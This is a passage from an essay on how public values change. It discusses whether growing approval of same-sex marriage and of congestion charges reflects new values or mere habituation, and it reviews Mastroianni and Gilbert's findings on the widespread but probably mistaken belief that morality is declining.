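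The rise in support for same-sex marriage is harder to classify. A woman who once thought such marriages wrong might change her mind because she has stopped caring about obedience to tradition, which would be a change of values. Or she might always have cared about loyal families and have learned from the couple next door that two men can form one. Her earlier self could check the second kind of reason, but a poll would record the same answer in both cases.

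The distinction matters to politicians who plan to rely on later approval. Börjesson recommends avoiding a referendum just before a charge begins, and ideally holding a trial first. This is sensible if voters underestimate the benefits. But if support rises mainly because people get used to the charge, the same advice would help a useless one survive. Eliasson also finds this troubling, and asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose an unpopular policy because voters will like it afterwards.

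### People who think morality is getting worse

Most people say that morality is declining, which we would not expect if people always approved of whatever their society had become. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert examined surveys going back about seventy years and found this belief in at least 60 countries. Most respondents reported a decline in answer to 84% of the American survey questions on the subject.

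The belief that each generation is less kind and honest than the last is probably mistaken. If it were true, reports of kindness should have become rarer over the decades. But when surveys asked people about the present, for example whether others treated them with respect, their answers hardly changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the past seems better than it was because people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and because bad memories lose their force faster than good ones.

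Younger people saw a decline too, so society's abandonment of the values of older people's youth doesn't fully explain the complaint. In the random-flip model, people who judged society by their present values would see steady improvement up to their own time, but most people evidently don't describe the recent past that way.

However, most of these surveys were about how people *behave*, such as whether they are honest or kind, not about which values a society should have. A grandmother may complain that today's children are rude and still be glad that teachers no longer cane them. She would count as seeing moral decline, although she approves of the change in her society's values. To find out how common this is, pollsters would have to ask separately whether people live up to their values and whether those values have improved.
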